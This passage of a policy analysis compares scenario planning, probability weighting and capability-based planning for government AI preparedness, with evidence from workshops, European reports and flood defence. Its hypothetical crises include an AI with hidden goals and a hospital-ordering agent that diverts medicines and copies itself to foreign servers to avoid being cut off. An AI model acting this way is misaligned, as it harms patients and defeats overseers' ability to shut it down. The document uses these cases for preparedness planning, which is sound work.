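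A fourth workshop compared ways of displaying the robust decision-making results. Afterwards, 75 percent of participants thought the agency's planners were better able to manage the effects of climate change than they had previously thought, and support for immediate spending on efficiency rose. Seeing many bad futures did not discourage them, perhaps because the researchers also presented measures that would help.

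However, 40 percent came away thinking bad climate outcomes were more likely. Some may have learned something about the climate, while others may have mistaken the share of simulated futures in which the plan failed for a probability.

These results have serious limitations. The slides don't report the number of participants and include no comparison with people who attended no workshop. RAND was asking people to rate a method it had developed itself. The questionnaires recorded opinions, which may differ from what people do when they have to choose.

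### Scenarios against forecasts in a fishery

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with both economic and environmental goals, under considerable uncertainty. Each participant used a computer dashboard to try out policies in a wide range of futures. The researchers randomly assigned participants a dashboard built around either scenarios or forecasts, and only the forecast version included likelihoods.

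Andrew Parker, one of the study's authors, described the design in a talk covered by Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). There were 79 possible combinations of policies, of which 18 had a relatively high expected value. Five of those 18 were also robust. Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. ("Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the difference was large.)

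People in the forecast group were also more likely to agree that they tended to imagine and plan for a single future. This is the opposite of the worry that leaving out probabilities pushes planners towards a single case. A probability distribution covers many futures, but a busy reader may remember only its centre.

However, all five robust strategies were among the 18 with a high expected value, so participants gave up little on average by choosing one. A government often has to give up much more, as with the hedge in the invented AI budget. If scenarios draw attention to the worst case whatever its probability, they could lead officials to spend too much on protection against something very unlikely. The experiment is good evidence that scenarios help people notice robust options, but it doesn't show that people using scenarios choose well when a robust option means giving up a lot.

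Parker himself warned that stories about the future can make the events they describe seem likelier than they are, and that presenting several together can wrongly suggest that the stories are equally likely. Added detail makes the first problem worse. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will outperform experts by 2030 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that the leading system will have hidden goals. The chance of both is 5 percent. But a vivid story containing both, like Britain's Take-Off scenario, may feel more probable than the simple statement that AI will outperform experts, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

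### Transport experts and flexible investments

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested professionals on decisions in their own field. They found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Business students in one became less confident in their forecasts after using scenarios, but psychology students in another became more confident. In the third, scenarios made students' choices depend less on how a problem was worded.

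The researchers ran day-long workshops at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal transportation agency, all in the United States. Experts, including company heads, transport executives and government planners, judged freight investments for the next 30 years. The host agencies told them their views would inform real plans.

Each expert answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop and then read one scenario. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, while making sure each group had a similar mix of employers. At the workshop, people with the same scenario discussed it together. Each person then divided 100 points among the proposed investments and vetoed at least one that seemed wasteful in that scenario. Afterward, all the groups watched videos of every scenario, compared their votes, and answered the original questionnaire again.

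At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. They made these 351 choices before the workshop and again after it.

| Strategy | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1: build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: set aside money for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

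This is some of the most relevant evidence for AI planning, because the experts still favored investing without choosing a single future to plan for. Even the most flexible strategy involved committing money and leaving only the choice of projects for later. But flexibility can turn into stalling if nobody decides what would settle that choice. The questionnaire also measured only which strategy people preferred.

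The study had no control group, so any day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have moved the experts towards flexibility. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, which may have hinted at the expected answer. Each person made 13 of the 351 choices, so the choices are not independent, but the statistical test treated them as if they were. The shift is probably less certain than the published figures indicate.

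The experts still chose the least flexible strategy half the time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some wanted to build immediately, whatever the future held, because American infrastructure was in such poor condition. Similar reasoning could apply to no-regret measures for AI, since keeping options open would only delay them.

The other two workshops measured confidence. At the port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements after working through several scenarios, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. At the state department, experts changed 55 percent of their judgements, again with no clear overall change in confidence. The share of investments they supported fell from 80 to 73 percent.

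People who worked with only one scenario tended to shift their judgments to fit it. At the port, experts who changed their minds about an investment became more favourable 47 percent of the time overall, but 63 percent when their group had found it useful in its scenario. The same could happen in a department that divides scenarios among teams or examines only the most dramatic one. If one team studies Take-Off and another studies Slow Burn, each will probably become more supportive of the measures that suit its own scenario, so they need to compare results before either writes its recommendations.

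In both workshops, the people who had been most certain beforehand changed about 36 percent of their judgements after a single scenario, compared with 56 percent of all judgements at the state department and 71 percent at the port. Some of them may have been right from the start, but this suggests that a scenario exercise will have the least effect on officials who are already sure how fast AI will advance.

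### How people read a numerical range

In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), the psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues examined how people interpret a range that gives only two endpoints, with no stories attached. Interpretations varied widely. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve, with the middle most probable, and adding a best estimate encouraged this reading.

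Across the OECD's scenarios, the longest software task that AI could complete in 2030 ranges from four hours to more than a month. A numerate official might assume that the answer is probably a week or two, and would then be planning for the middle case without having consciously decided to ignore the extremes.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) found that people's motives and worldviews also influenced how they read an ambiguous range. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. This supports the earlier suspicion that a growth ministry and a security agency could each read the same document as predicting the future it prefers. It also suggests an easy improvement, which is to state next to the range whether the middle is more likely than the ends, or that the authors don't know.

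### From workshops to ministries

These experiments are a weak test of whether ranges cause paralysis, because they gave people little chance to put off a decision. The fishery participants had to recommend a strategy, and the port experts had to answer yes or no. At the state transportation department, experts could answer "do not know", but the analysis of confidence covered only cases in which they answered yes or no both before and after the workshop. If the scenarios had left some experts unable to decide, that analysis would have excluded their answers.

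The water and transport workshops also provide little evidence about how strongly people favour a middle scenario. Both used a standard technique that combines opposite outcomes of a few factors, which usually produces four contrasting futures with no obvious middle, unlike Britain's three AI trajectories.

The participants also had little at stake. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not accountable for what they recommended. A minister who pays for emergency preparations that are never needed has to defend the spending, while one who planned for the central case can point out that almost everyone else did too. Lempert notes that decision-makers may try to look more confident than they are, or stress uncertainty to block an action they dislike, but participants managing an imaginary fishery have little reason to do either.

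Ministers often see a range only after several people have summarised it, and caveats can be lost in the process. At the same event as Parker, the RAND researcher Jody Wong cited the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. A later investigation found that officials had removed expressions of uncertainty from the public document or not made them clear enough. An experiment in which everyone reads the original range can't detect this problem.

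Even people who attend the same exercise can interpret it differently. Lempert describes a study of a government-sponsored scenario project whose participants split into three groups with contradictory ideas of what the scenarios meant. Each group published its own report.

The closest evidence about ministers is a case study from Israel, whose coalition government had to decide how much to rely on natural gas. Analysts compared four strategies and found that the choice depended mostly on one unknown, the cost of imported liquefied gas relative to gas from Israel's own deep-water fields. They recommended investing in the domestic fields and preparing import facilities without completing them yet. According to Lempert, the analysis helped ministers with very different priorities discuss a contentious question. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison, so we can't tell whether an ordinary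 briefing would have worked as well.

The experiments are therefore more informative about agency staff who draft options than about ministers who choose between them. For drafting, the evidence leans towards unweighted scenarios, which seem to make people more likely to consider several futures and look for robust or flexible plans. Nothing in it suggests that seeing several futures alone stops competent people from deciding. If a department does stall over AI scenarios, the cause may be institutional. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, concludes that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy when they lack support or organisations don't build them into their work.

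None of these experiments used AI scenarios. RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have developed a procedure that comes close to what an AI experiment would need. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, analysts attach forecasting questions to scenarios and brief policymakers again as the answers come in. One of its examples covers how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. The procedure is designed for running briefings and does not test whether they improve decisions.

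In such a test, researchers could randomly give officials the OECD's four scenarios alone, the same scenarios with rough probabilities, or a single forecast. Each official would then divide a fixed budget among preparations for slow, steady and very rapid progress, or pay a penalty to decide later. The share who chose to wait would measure stalling, and the share who spent nearly everything on steady progress would measure middle-case planning. Some officials should also have to defend their choice to a mock parliamentary committee, to see whether fear of blame changes what they choose.

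The main difficulty would be finding enough officials. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 65 versus 50 percent would require about 170 people per group if each made one decision, or just over 500 officials across the three groups. The federal transportation agency had 27 experts.

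## Two searches for measures that suit every scenario in Europe

Working from scenarios seems to make people more likely to look for robust plans, and in 2026 two European organisations published the results of their searches for robust AI policies. *AI Preparedness*, a report by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues for the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), tested more than forty policy options against five scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, and kept twenty. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, by the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit that promotes AI skills and adoption, assigned three scenarios probabilities of 5, 50 and 45 percent before listing any measures.

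Both organisations wrote for European governments, so comparing their lists gives some idea of whether probabilities change the advice. The comparison is imperfect because the organisations also have different missions and used different scenarios.

### Seven scorers and forty options

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its scenarios in *The future of AI* (2025). They differ mainly in how fast AI advances and whether one actor or several control it. In Plateau, progress runs into technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and neglect safety. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international agreements. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own research.

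Much of the longlist came from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Janků and colleagues added options from academic papers and similar policy reports.

Seven CFG staff members then independently scored every option. They rated each option's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3. To assess robustness, they noted the scenarios where it would be especially valuable and any where it could do harm. Each also recorded their overall confidence in the option and chose a personal top ten.

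The final set contained twenty options that did well across the scenarios, with extra weight given to confidence and top-ten votes. The selection process also sought options that were concrete enough to carry out and a set that worked as a package. An option was flagged as controversial if at least three scorers saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about, but flagged options could still be selected.

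Flagging disagreement is a good idea, because an average can hide it. But the published scorecards don't show the flags, and the individual votes and rejected options are unpublished, so a reader can't tell whether an option got seven top-ten votes or two. The robustness test also differs between the summary, where options must perform well in all five scenarios, and the annex, where they need only have value in several.

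### Probabilities first, then measures

The appliedAI Institute calls its scenarios "projections" because they cover only the speed of AI progress over the next 36 months. The three projections are Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated. To weight them, the institute examined four drivers: new architectures and training methods, the ability of AI agents to work alone, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It described what each driver would look like in each projection, compared these descriptions with recent evidence, and combined the results by judgement rather than with a formula.

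The appliedAI Institute gave Plateau only 5 percent because all four drivers would have to stall at once. It split the rest almost evenly because it was unsure whether AI that helps with AI research would keep speeding up its own development. Its case for acceleration rests partly on the fact that the heads of leading AI companies expect very powerful systems soon. They know the technology well, but they also benefit when investors believe them. The institute's website shows the same probabilities after a review in August 2026, but that review came before METR and OpenAI published evidence of faster progress that autumn.

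The institute then described the effects of each projection in ten areas, from the labour market to local government, and derived measures from these effects. It called a measure no-regret if governments would need it in every projection, and gave it a probability of 100 percent. It called the other measures conditional, and gave them a probability of 95 percent if they would matter in both Continued Pace and Accelerated, or 45 percent if they would matter mainly in Accelerated. It also rated each measure's potential impact and urgency.

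The institute doesn't report who did this scoring or how they settled disagreements, and it had not yet set up the expert panel it plans. Its summary lists 19 no-regret and 12 conditional measures, but the full inventory contains 20 and 13. The website also lists 33 measures, with eight of the conditional ones at 95 percent and five at 45 percent.

### Three measures in five futures

CFG describes each option's value in each scenario with a word or short phrase. Its ratings for three of the options are below. CFG doesn't define these terms, so it is unclear whether "critical" is stronger than "essential".

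| Scenario | Hire AI experts into government | AI-powered cyber defence | "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable |
| Big AI | Important | Essential | Important |
| Arms Race | Essential | Critical | Critical |
| Diplomacy | Vital | Important | Critical |
| Takeoff | Essential | Critical | Highly valuable |

Every rating in the table is favourable. Across all twenty options, the lowest ratings from the Centre for Future Generations are "less relevant", "less urgent" and the like. The Centre rated no option as harmful in any scenario, although it warns that a measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. The selection may have excluded every harmful option, but each of these three still has a weakness in at least one scenario.

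Hiring experts at close to industry pay is useful in most of the scenarios, though for different reasons. Officials need technical staff to regulate dominant companies in Big AI, to check compliance with treaties in Diplomacy, and to judge risks quickly in Takeoff. The case for hiring them is weak in Plateau, because in one ending AI shares crash and start-ups close, so a government that had waited could hire similar people for less. It would have gone without their advice in the meantime but avoided years of high salaries.

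Janků and colleagues illustrate the harm from a lack of expertise with a Dutch advisory report that took three and a half years to write and did not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They say the report came out three weeks before ChatGPT, but their footnote cites a publication from November 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. The example still shows how slow commissioned advice can be, but the earlier date makes it weaker evidence that the advisers missed something obvious.

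AI-powered cyber defence has the strongest case in the slower scenarios, because attackers already use AI. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a spying campaign in which attackers used its Claude model against major organisations around the world. CFG's other Plateau ending includes a wave of ransomware attacks on shops, transport firms and local governments, after a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model and uncensored versions spread online.

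The measure could backfire in Takeoff. If the defensive systems had hidden goals, as the leading system does in Britain's Take-Off scenario, installing them throughout critical infrastructure would give them access to everything they were supposed to protect. Janků and colleagues do warn that defensive AI can itself become a target, and recommend constant testing.

The CERN for AI would be an international research institution modelled on Europe's particle physics laboratory, with enough computing power to study the most advanced systems. In Arms Race and Diplomacy, it would help Europe check other countries' and companies' claims about their AI. The authors argue that it has "limited downside" in Plateau because safety expertise would remain useful, but they also insist that a small version would achieve little. The institution's computing power, its most expensive part, would lose much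 of its value in Plateau, where more computing power stops producing much better AI. In Takeoff, the institution could contribute very little if it were still recruiting staff when rapid progress began.

### How far the lists overlap

Six of CFG's twenty options have a fairly close counterpart on appliedAI's list, though a stricter or looser match would change the count.

| CFG option | appliedAI counterpart | appliedAI category |
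|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | AI competence centres | No-regret |
| Create a CERN for AI | Ambitious research on new AI architectures | No-regret |
| Prepare tax systems for automation | Tax the value that AI agents create | No-regret |
| Teach AI skills and detect synthetic media | AI teaching platform, and a response system for digital manipulation | No-regret |
| Expand computing capacity | Expand computing capacity and energy supply | Conditional, 95% |
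| Deploy AI-powered cyber defence | Prepare for cyberattacks by AI agents | Conditional, 95% |

A few more measures overlap in part; for instance, both organisations want more international coordination on AI safety. Otherwise the lists reflect each organisation's interests. CFG, which is concerned with Europe's place in the world, recommends unified capital markets, bargaining power through semiconductors, and technology for verifying AI treaties. The appliedAI Institute recommends retraining, new kinds of exams, help for small firms and guides for local governments. It does not recommend funding AI safety research, which CFG rates as very urgent.

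The choice of scenarios probably explains some of this too. Big AI, Arms Race and Diplomacy are partly about who controls AI and how governments treat each other, so bargaining power and treaty verification have obvious uses in them. appliedAI's projections differ only in speed, so these measures are less likely to stand out.

The disagreement over cyber defence is the most puzzling. The institute defines no-regret measures to include those that address effects already emerging, and it cites emerging attacks by AI agents as evidence for its no-regret measure against digital manipulation. By that definition, preparing for such attacks should also be no-regret, but the institute makes it conditional.

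### What the probabilities changed

The probabilities did not determine which measures were no-regret, because a measure that governments need in every projection has a probability of 100 percent however likely each projection is. They also could not change the order of the three groups. If appliedAI had given each projection a one-in-three probability, the groups would have had probabilities of 100, 67 and 33 percent instead of 100, 95 and 45.

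They did change the gap between the groups. At 95 percent, a conditional measure is almost as safe as a no-regret one, so a government has little reason to wait before expanding its computing capacity, but at 67 percent, waiting for more evidence might be sensible.

Even so, the institute's website orders its measures by how soon they matter, not by probability. A mechanism for responding to sudden leaps in AI capability, which has a probability of 45 percent, comes 13th, ahead of ten no-regret measures.

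The two searches differed more in how they treated measures that matter mainly under rapid progress. The appliedAI Institute kept five, including plans for severe job losses and emergency taxes in case revenue from wages collapses. CFG preferred robust, politically feasible options to those that depended heavily on one scenario, and none of its twenty is meant for Takeoff alone. In 2025, CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* had called for stress tests of the labour market, but these are not among the twenty. It is unclear whether the scorers rejected them or never considered them.

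According to the Centre for Future Generations, the people who wrote the longlist concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and they wanted Europe to treat that prospect as a core strategic concern. A search for measures that also suit a plateau is likely to work against that aim by discarding the most specific preparations for AGI.

The Canadian workshop avoided this without probabilities by keeping a separate list of "necessary bets". But a minister may find it harder to ignore a measure labelled "45 percent" than one labelled "useful in one scenario".

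CFG's selection might also have changed if it had weighted the scenarios. CFG describes making European industries essential partners for AI companies as "less relevant" in Takeoff, and partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan as only moderately valuable there. If Takeoff had a weight of 45 percent, both options would become less attractive relative to AI safety research, which CFG calls essential in that scenario.

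### Is anything free of regret?

A no-regret measure should be worth its cost in every scenario, but neither organisation estimated costs for its measures. CFG's scorers counted heavy demands on resources as part of an option's difficulty, and the appliedAI Institute did not score cost. Their lists therefore show which measures would be useful in many futures, but not whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

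Suppose a labour ministry has €100 million and can afford only one measure. A retraining programme would produce benefits of €130 million in every projection, so it is no-regret. An emergency income scheme would produce benefits of €400 million if AI caused mass unemployment and nothing otherwise. The scheme is the better choice if the chance of mass unemployment is above 32.5 percent (130 divided by 400). A ministry that funded the no-regret list first would not make this comparison.

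At appliedAI's 45 percent, the emergency scheme would be the better choice, with an expected benefit of €180 million. But 45 percent is the probability of rapid AI progress, which may not cause mass unemployment. If it did so only half the time, and slower progress never did, the chance of mass unemployment would be 22.5 percent and the scheme's expected benefit would be €90 million. Retraining would then be better. The institute's labels use the probability of a projection as the probability that governments will need a measure.

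Officials' time is limited too. The appliedAI Institute points out that large public IT purchases often take 12 to 24 months and that legal staff are already stretched, but it wants governments to start all twenty no-regret measures immediately. CFG warns against picking only some of its options, since a CERN for AI would need the computing capacity that another option provides. It admits that its scoring did not account for these connections. If governments carried out only half the list, some of the measures they chose could be worth much less than their ratings suggest.

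Both organisations partly answer this by setting priorities. CFG rates six options as very urgent, including hiring experts and protecting AI models against misuse, but its conclusion replaces those two with simpler regulation and semiconductor policy. CFG has a better answer for Special Compute Zones, areas where companies could quickly get permission to build data centres. Companies would pay for most of the construction and build only if there was demand, so the government would lose little in a plateau.

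Another problem is that authors may judge their own existing proposals robust. Three of the six people who wrote CFG's list had also helped write the AGI report that supplied much of the longlist. Before its staff scored the proposals, CFG had already promoted a CERN for AI in a submission on AI in science, and had argued for Special Compute Zones and better recruitment at the EU's AI Office. In a submission on EU foresight, it used its own scenarios to argue for treaty verification, which is also among the twenty.

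The pattern is similar at the appliedAI Institute, which gives itself a role in 11 of the 20 no-regret measures, and would lead five of them, but has a role in only one of the 13 conditional measures. It also counts its own report as a contribution to two of the no-regret measures.

One innocent explanation is that an organisation may have worked on training or safety research for years because it is useful in many futures. The appliedAI Institute also says it listed what Europe needed before choosing its own projects. CFG had its staff score independently and acknowledges that their judgements were subjective, but seven colleagues can score independently and still share the same assumptions. Scores from people at rival organisations, or from officials who would have to cut something else to pay for the measures, would be more convincing.

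Critics could also write some of the scenarios. A post called *Europe 2031*, written in reply to a scenario of the same name about the consequences of European inaction on AI, sketches a future in which Europe builds huge data centres, sacrifices local standards and still gains little power over American AI companies. Special Compute Zones would look much less robust in that future than in any of CFG's five scenarios. A person quoted in the Science|Business article *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* supports some investment in new kinds of AI but warns Europe not to bet everything on them, because Europe is so far behind. That warning is a reason to ask how much appliedAI's no-regret research programme would cost and what Europe would give up to pay for it.

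## Scoring the crisis powers a government would need

The two European searches assessed how proposed policies would fare in several futures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, an August 2026 pilot by Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues, instead starts with crises and sets out what a government would need to be able to do in each. It doesn't estimate which crisis is most likely.

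This approach is known as capability-based planning, where "capabilities" means what governments can do, not what AI systems can do. One example is the power to shut down a dangerous model, which takes staff and equipment as well as legal authority. Officials can plan for a company's unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud servers without estimating how likely that is. They can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order the servers switched off.

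### The American list

Defence planners were already using this approach when the United States applied it to civil emergencies in the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* describes how officials wrote 15 catastrophe scenarios, listed the tasks responders would have to carry out, and identified 36 areas in which governments would need capabilities.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which, according to Mengesha and colleagues, skewed the list away from other threats. In October 2006 Congress passed a law requiring the scenarios to "reflect the relative risk of all hazards". That requirement is reasonable for hurricanes and earthquakes, which have long records, but it would be much harder to meet for AI because experts disagree about the relative risks.

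### Britain's influenza plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that the British government had also relied too heavily on a single pandemic scenario, influenza, and had planned to cope with the disease rather than stop it spreading.

The 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for human disease. In one, influenza killed 820,000 people, and in the other, a new disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 killed 200. The influenza scenario left out measures to slow the spread, because officials thought their effect was too hard to predict. The SARS scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario required tracing on a national scale, so planners gave too little thought to the staff and technology it would need.

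Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure on not anticipating that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. The Inquiry's explanation is broader and more convincing, because a government with no plan for suppressing any pandemic would have struggled even if everyone infected had shown symptoms.

The episode also shows how capability-based planning can fail. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Britain already used its risk assessment to identify the capabilities it needed. The resulting list was poor because the scenarios were too narrow. Hammond added that her secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios.

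Having a probability did not help much either. Officials told the health secretary that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 percent in any given year. The estimate was defensible, and influenza remains the greatest pandemic risk, but the figure did not prompt preparation for other kinds of pandemic. The Inquiry concluded that planners should give likelihood less weight. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the government is considering multiple scenarios for each risk as part of a review of its method, with changes due from 2027.

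### Why the risk assessment excludes AI crises

The government's 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, required a credible possibility that a risk would occur within two years. Officials generally also needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or evidence that attackers had the intent and ability to cause the harm. They could set a risk aside if there was too little evidence to assess it.

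The 2014 and 2016 assessments had a floor of 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is also about 1 in 100,000 a year. The important change in 2019 was therefore the shorter horizon. Suppose AI can't escape human control before 2029, but has a 10 percent chance of doing so each year from then on. At the start of 2026, a two-year assessment would put the risk at zero, and a five-year assessment would put it at 19 percent.

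The minimum likelihood is so low that even someone very sceptical about AI risk might think a loss of control exceeds it. The evidence requirement is harder to meet, because there are no past cases to count.

According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the two-year horizon that Mengesha and colleagues describe as current now applies only to deliberate attacks, while accidents and natural hazards have a five-year horizon. An accidental loss of control of AI could therefore qualify more easily than before. But the government still classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses such long-term problems separately from sudden emergencies.

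In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. However, the government's National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 response capabilities, uses the official worst cases for emergencies, so it may never consider a crisis that appears only in a department's separate register.

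### From a crisis to a score

The pilot covers four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, the team asked three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether the AI is in a few hands or many, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun improving itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination, choosing the most severe if several fitted. Four kinds of threat should therefore give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

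The team wrote each power as an action on a target. "Containment and cut-off" applied to "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. The full list has 65 powers.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose hospitals use an AI agent to order medicines. On day 1, it starts diverting deliveries to pursue a goal its developer never intended. On day 3, officials trace the shortages to the agent, and on day 10 it copies itself to servers abroad. The power being scored is the power to order the developer and its cloud providers to cut the agent off.

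A rater first decides when the government would use the power. The government needs it from day 1, but officials don't learn this until day 3, when the agent is still within reach. The rater therefore scores most criteria as if the government acted on day 3.

| Criterion | Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the crisis create a need for this power? | Yes | The agent is diverting medicines |
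| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome, from 1 to 3? | 3 | The diversions stop |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes | A warning would leave many copies running |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do, from 1 to 3? | 2 | Hospitals lose a system they depend on |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | Getting legal authority would take weeks |

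To score "deployable", the rater considers the last moment before delay makes the power less effective or more harmful. Here, that moment is just before day 10.

The team then applied five decision rules, each representing a strategy a government might adopt. A power's result under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | What the power must do to pass | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
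| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects | Pass |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Pass |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute | Pass |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing rule in a crisis that threatens human existence | Fail |

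"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than usual. A power can rank first under this rule without helping in every scenario, and the rule doesn't count the cost of building it.

### Results for 13 of the 65 powers

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 powers, each at most twice. The full grid of 65 powers and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, so the pilot covered about a fifth of it. The researchers did the rating themselves, and they treat the rankings as illustrations of the method. They also tried using language models as raters, which could speed up the work if the models' judgements matched those of experts.

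Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which cutting off deployed AI came top, passing in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passed in just 4 percent. If there were 28 scenarios, those figures equal nine scenarios and one, so a second scorer who judged two or three crises differently could noticeably change a power's result.

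It makes sense that coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one. The scoring conventions probably favour coordination too, because raters assume that the powers needed before the one they are scoring are missing and that those needed after it are available. They can therefore assume, when scoring the mobilisation of institutions, that those institutions will be able to contain the AI, but when scoring containment they have to assume that nobody has done the preparatory work. A real government might mobilise quickly but have no way to shut anything down.

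All but one of the 13 powers generally needed preparation before the crisis. The gap between what crises required and what governments could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 percent) and cyber threats (36 percent), where existing institutions could meet some of the need.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 powers at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that starts at the top of the ranking and works down could therefore build several powers and still be unable to stop the crisis. Even if it built all 12, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 28 percent. One scenario about winning the race to human-level AI, by contrast, had no indispensable powers. The list may lack the relevant power,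 or an emergency response may not be able to solve the problem.

### Can a government act before it agrees on likelihoods?

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays similar under most decision rules in a full study, a government could act before agreeing on likelihoods or on how much risk to accept. The pilot offers some support for the claim about risk, but less than it seems to. All five rules use the same ratings, and four of them accept partial effectiveness, so they were likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth rule, which required a decisive effect, ranked a different power first.

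The pilot doesn't test the part about likelihoods, because it varies the decision rule but counts every eligible scenario equally within each rule. The researchers acknowledge that without explicit weights, their choice of scenarios acts as the weighting.

That choice leans towards rapid progress. When the team compared its crises with Britain's five AI scenarios for 2030, every crisis fitted at least two of them, but Slow Burn was only 14 percent compatible. Most of the crises imply a world closer to Take-Off. Fitting two scenarios out of five is not enough to justify the team's conclusion that the powers are no-regret under the government's own range. An official who expects Slow Burn could reasonably reply that most of these crises won't happen by 2030.

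The bias is understandable because the team deliberately studied the most severe threats and chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted. But the American list had a similar problem, as terrorism dominated its scenarios and therefore its capabilities. The team could check how much the bias matters by recalculating the rankings using only the crises that fit Slow Burn. If coordination still ranked first, the case for acting without agreed likelihoods would be much stronger.

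Even now, the claim is reasonable for coordination that takes few resources. The pilot's recommendations include naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts the government already has with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. These steps would also help in ordinary cyberattacks, so officials who disagree about Take-Off can still support them.

The claim is much weaker for containment. The power to cut off any AI system at short notice could be expensive to build, and a government could abuse it, for example by shutting down a service that its critics use. The pilot's scoring assumes that the government acts in good faith, although concentration of power is one of the pilot's four threats. Whether the protection is worth the risk of abuse depends partly on how likely a loss of control is, so officials have to consider that likelihood.

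Britain could try the method without creating a new institution, by adding a few AI crises to its next National Capabilities Assessment. At least one should be compatible with Slow Burn, and at least one should combine several emergencies. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticises existing plans for treating emergencies separately when they could happen together or set each other off. Assessing an AI-enabled cyberattack that also cut off water and electricity would show whether departments were relying on the same few technical staff.

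## Adaptive triggers, from flood defences to AI capability thresholds

Officials who can't justify an expensive measure now may still be able to agree on what evidence would justify it later. An adaptive pathway is a plan built from such agreements. It lists the available measures, the indicators to watch, the indicator level at which each measure becomes necessary, and the points where planners could switch to a different sequence of measures. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has followed one in the Thames Estuary since 2012.

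### London's flood plan

The plan, Thames Estuary 2100, covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers. The best known is the Thames Barrier in east London, whose gates close against storm tides. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out the order of the work.

| Deadline | Work |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some walls downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm, and choose the barrier's successor |
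| 2050 | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the upgraded or new barrier working, and raise downstream walls by another 100–150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates working |

The heights in this sequence are fixed, but the dates can change. If projections of sea-level rise increase, the agency can set earlier deadlines for the same work. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can support the same plan, because they only have to agree on what to do at each water level.

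The agency has seven options for 2070, including upgrading the existing barrier and building a new one further downstream. To keep them all open until it chooses, it needs rights to land for each one, in an area where demand for land is very high.

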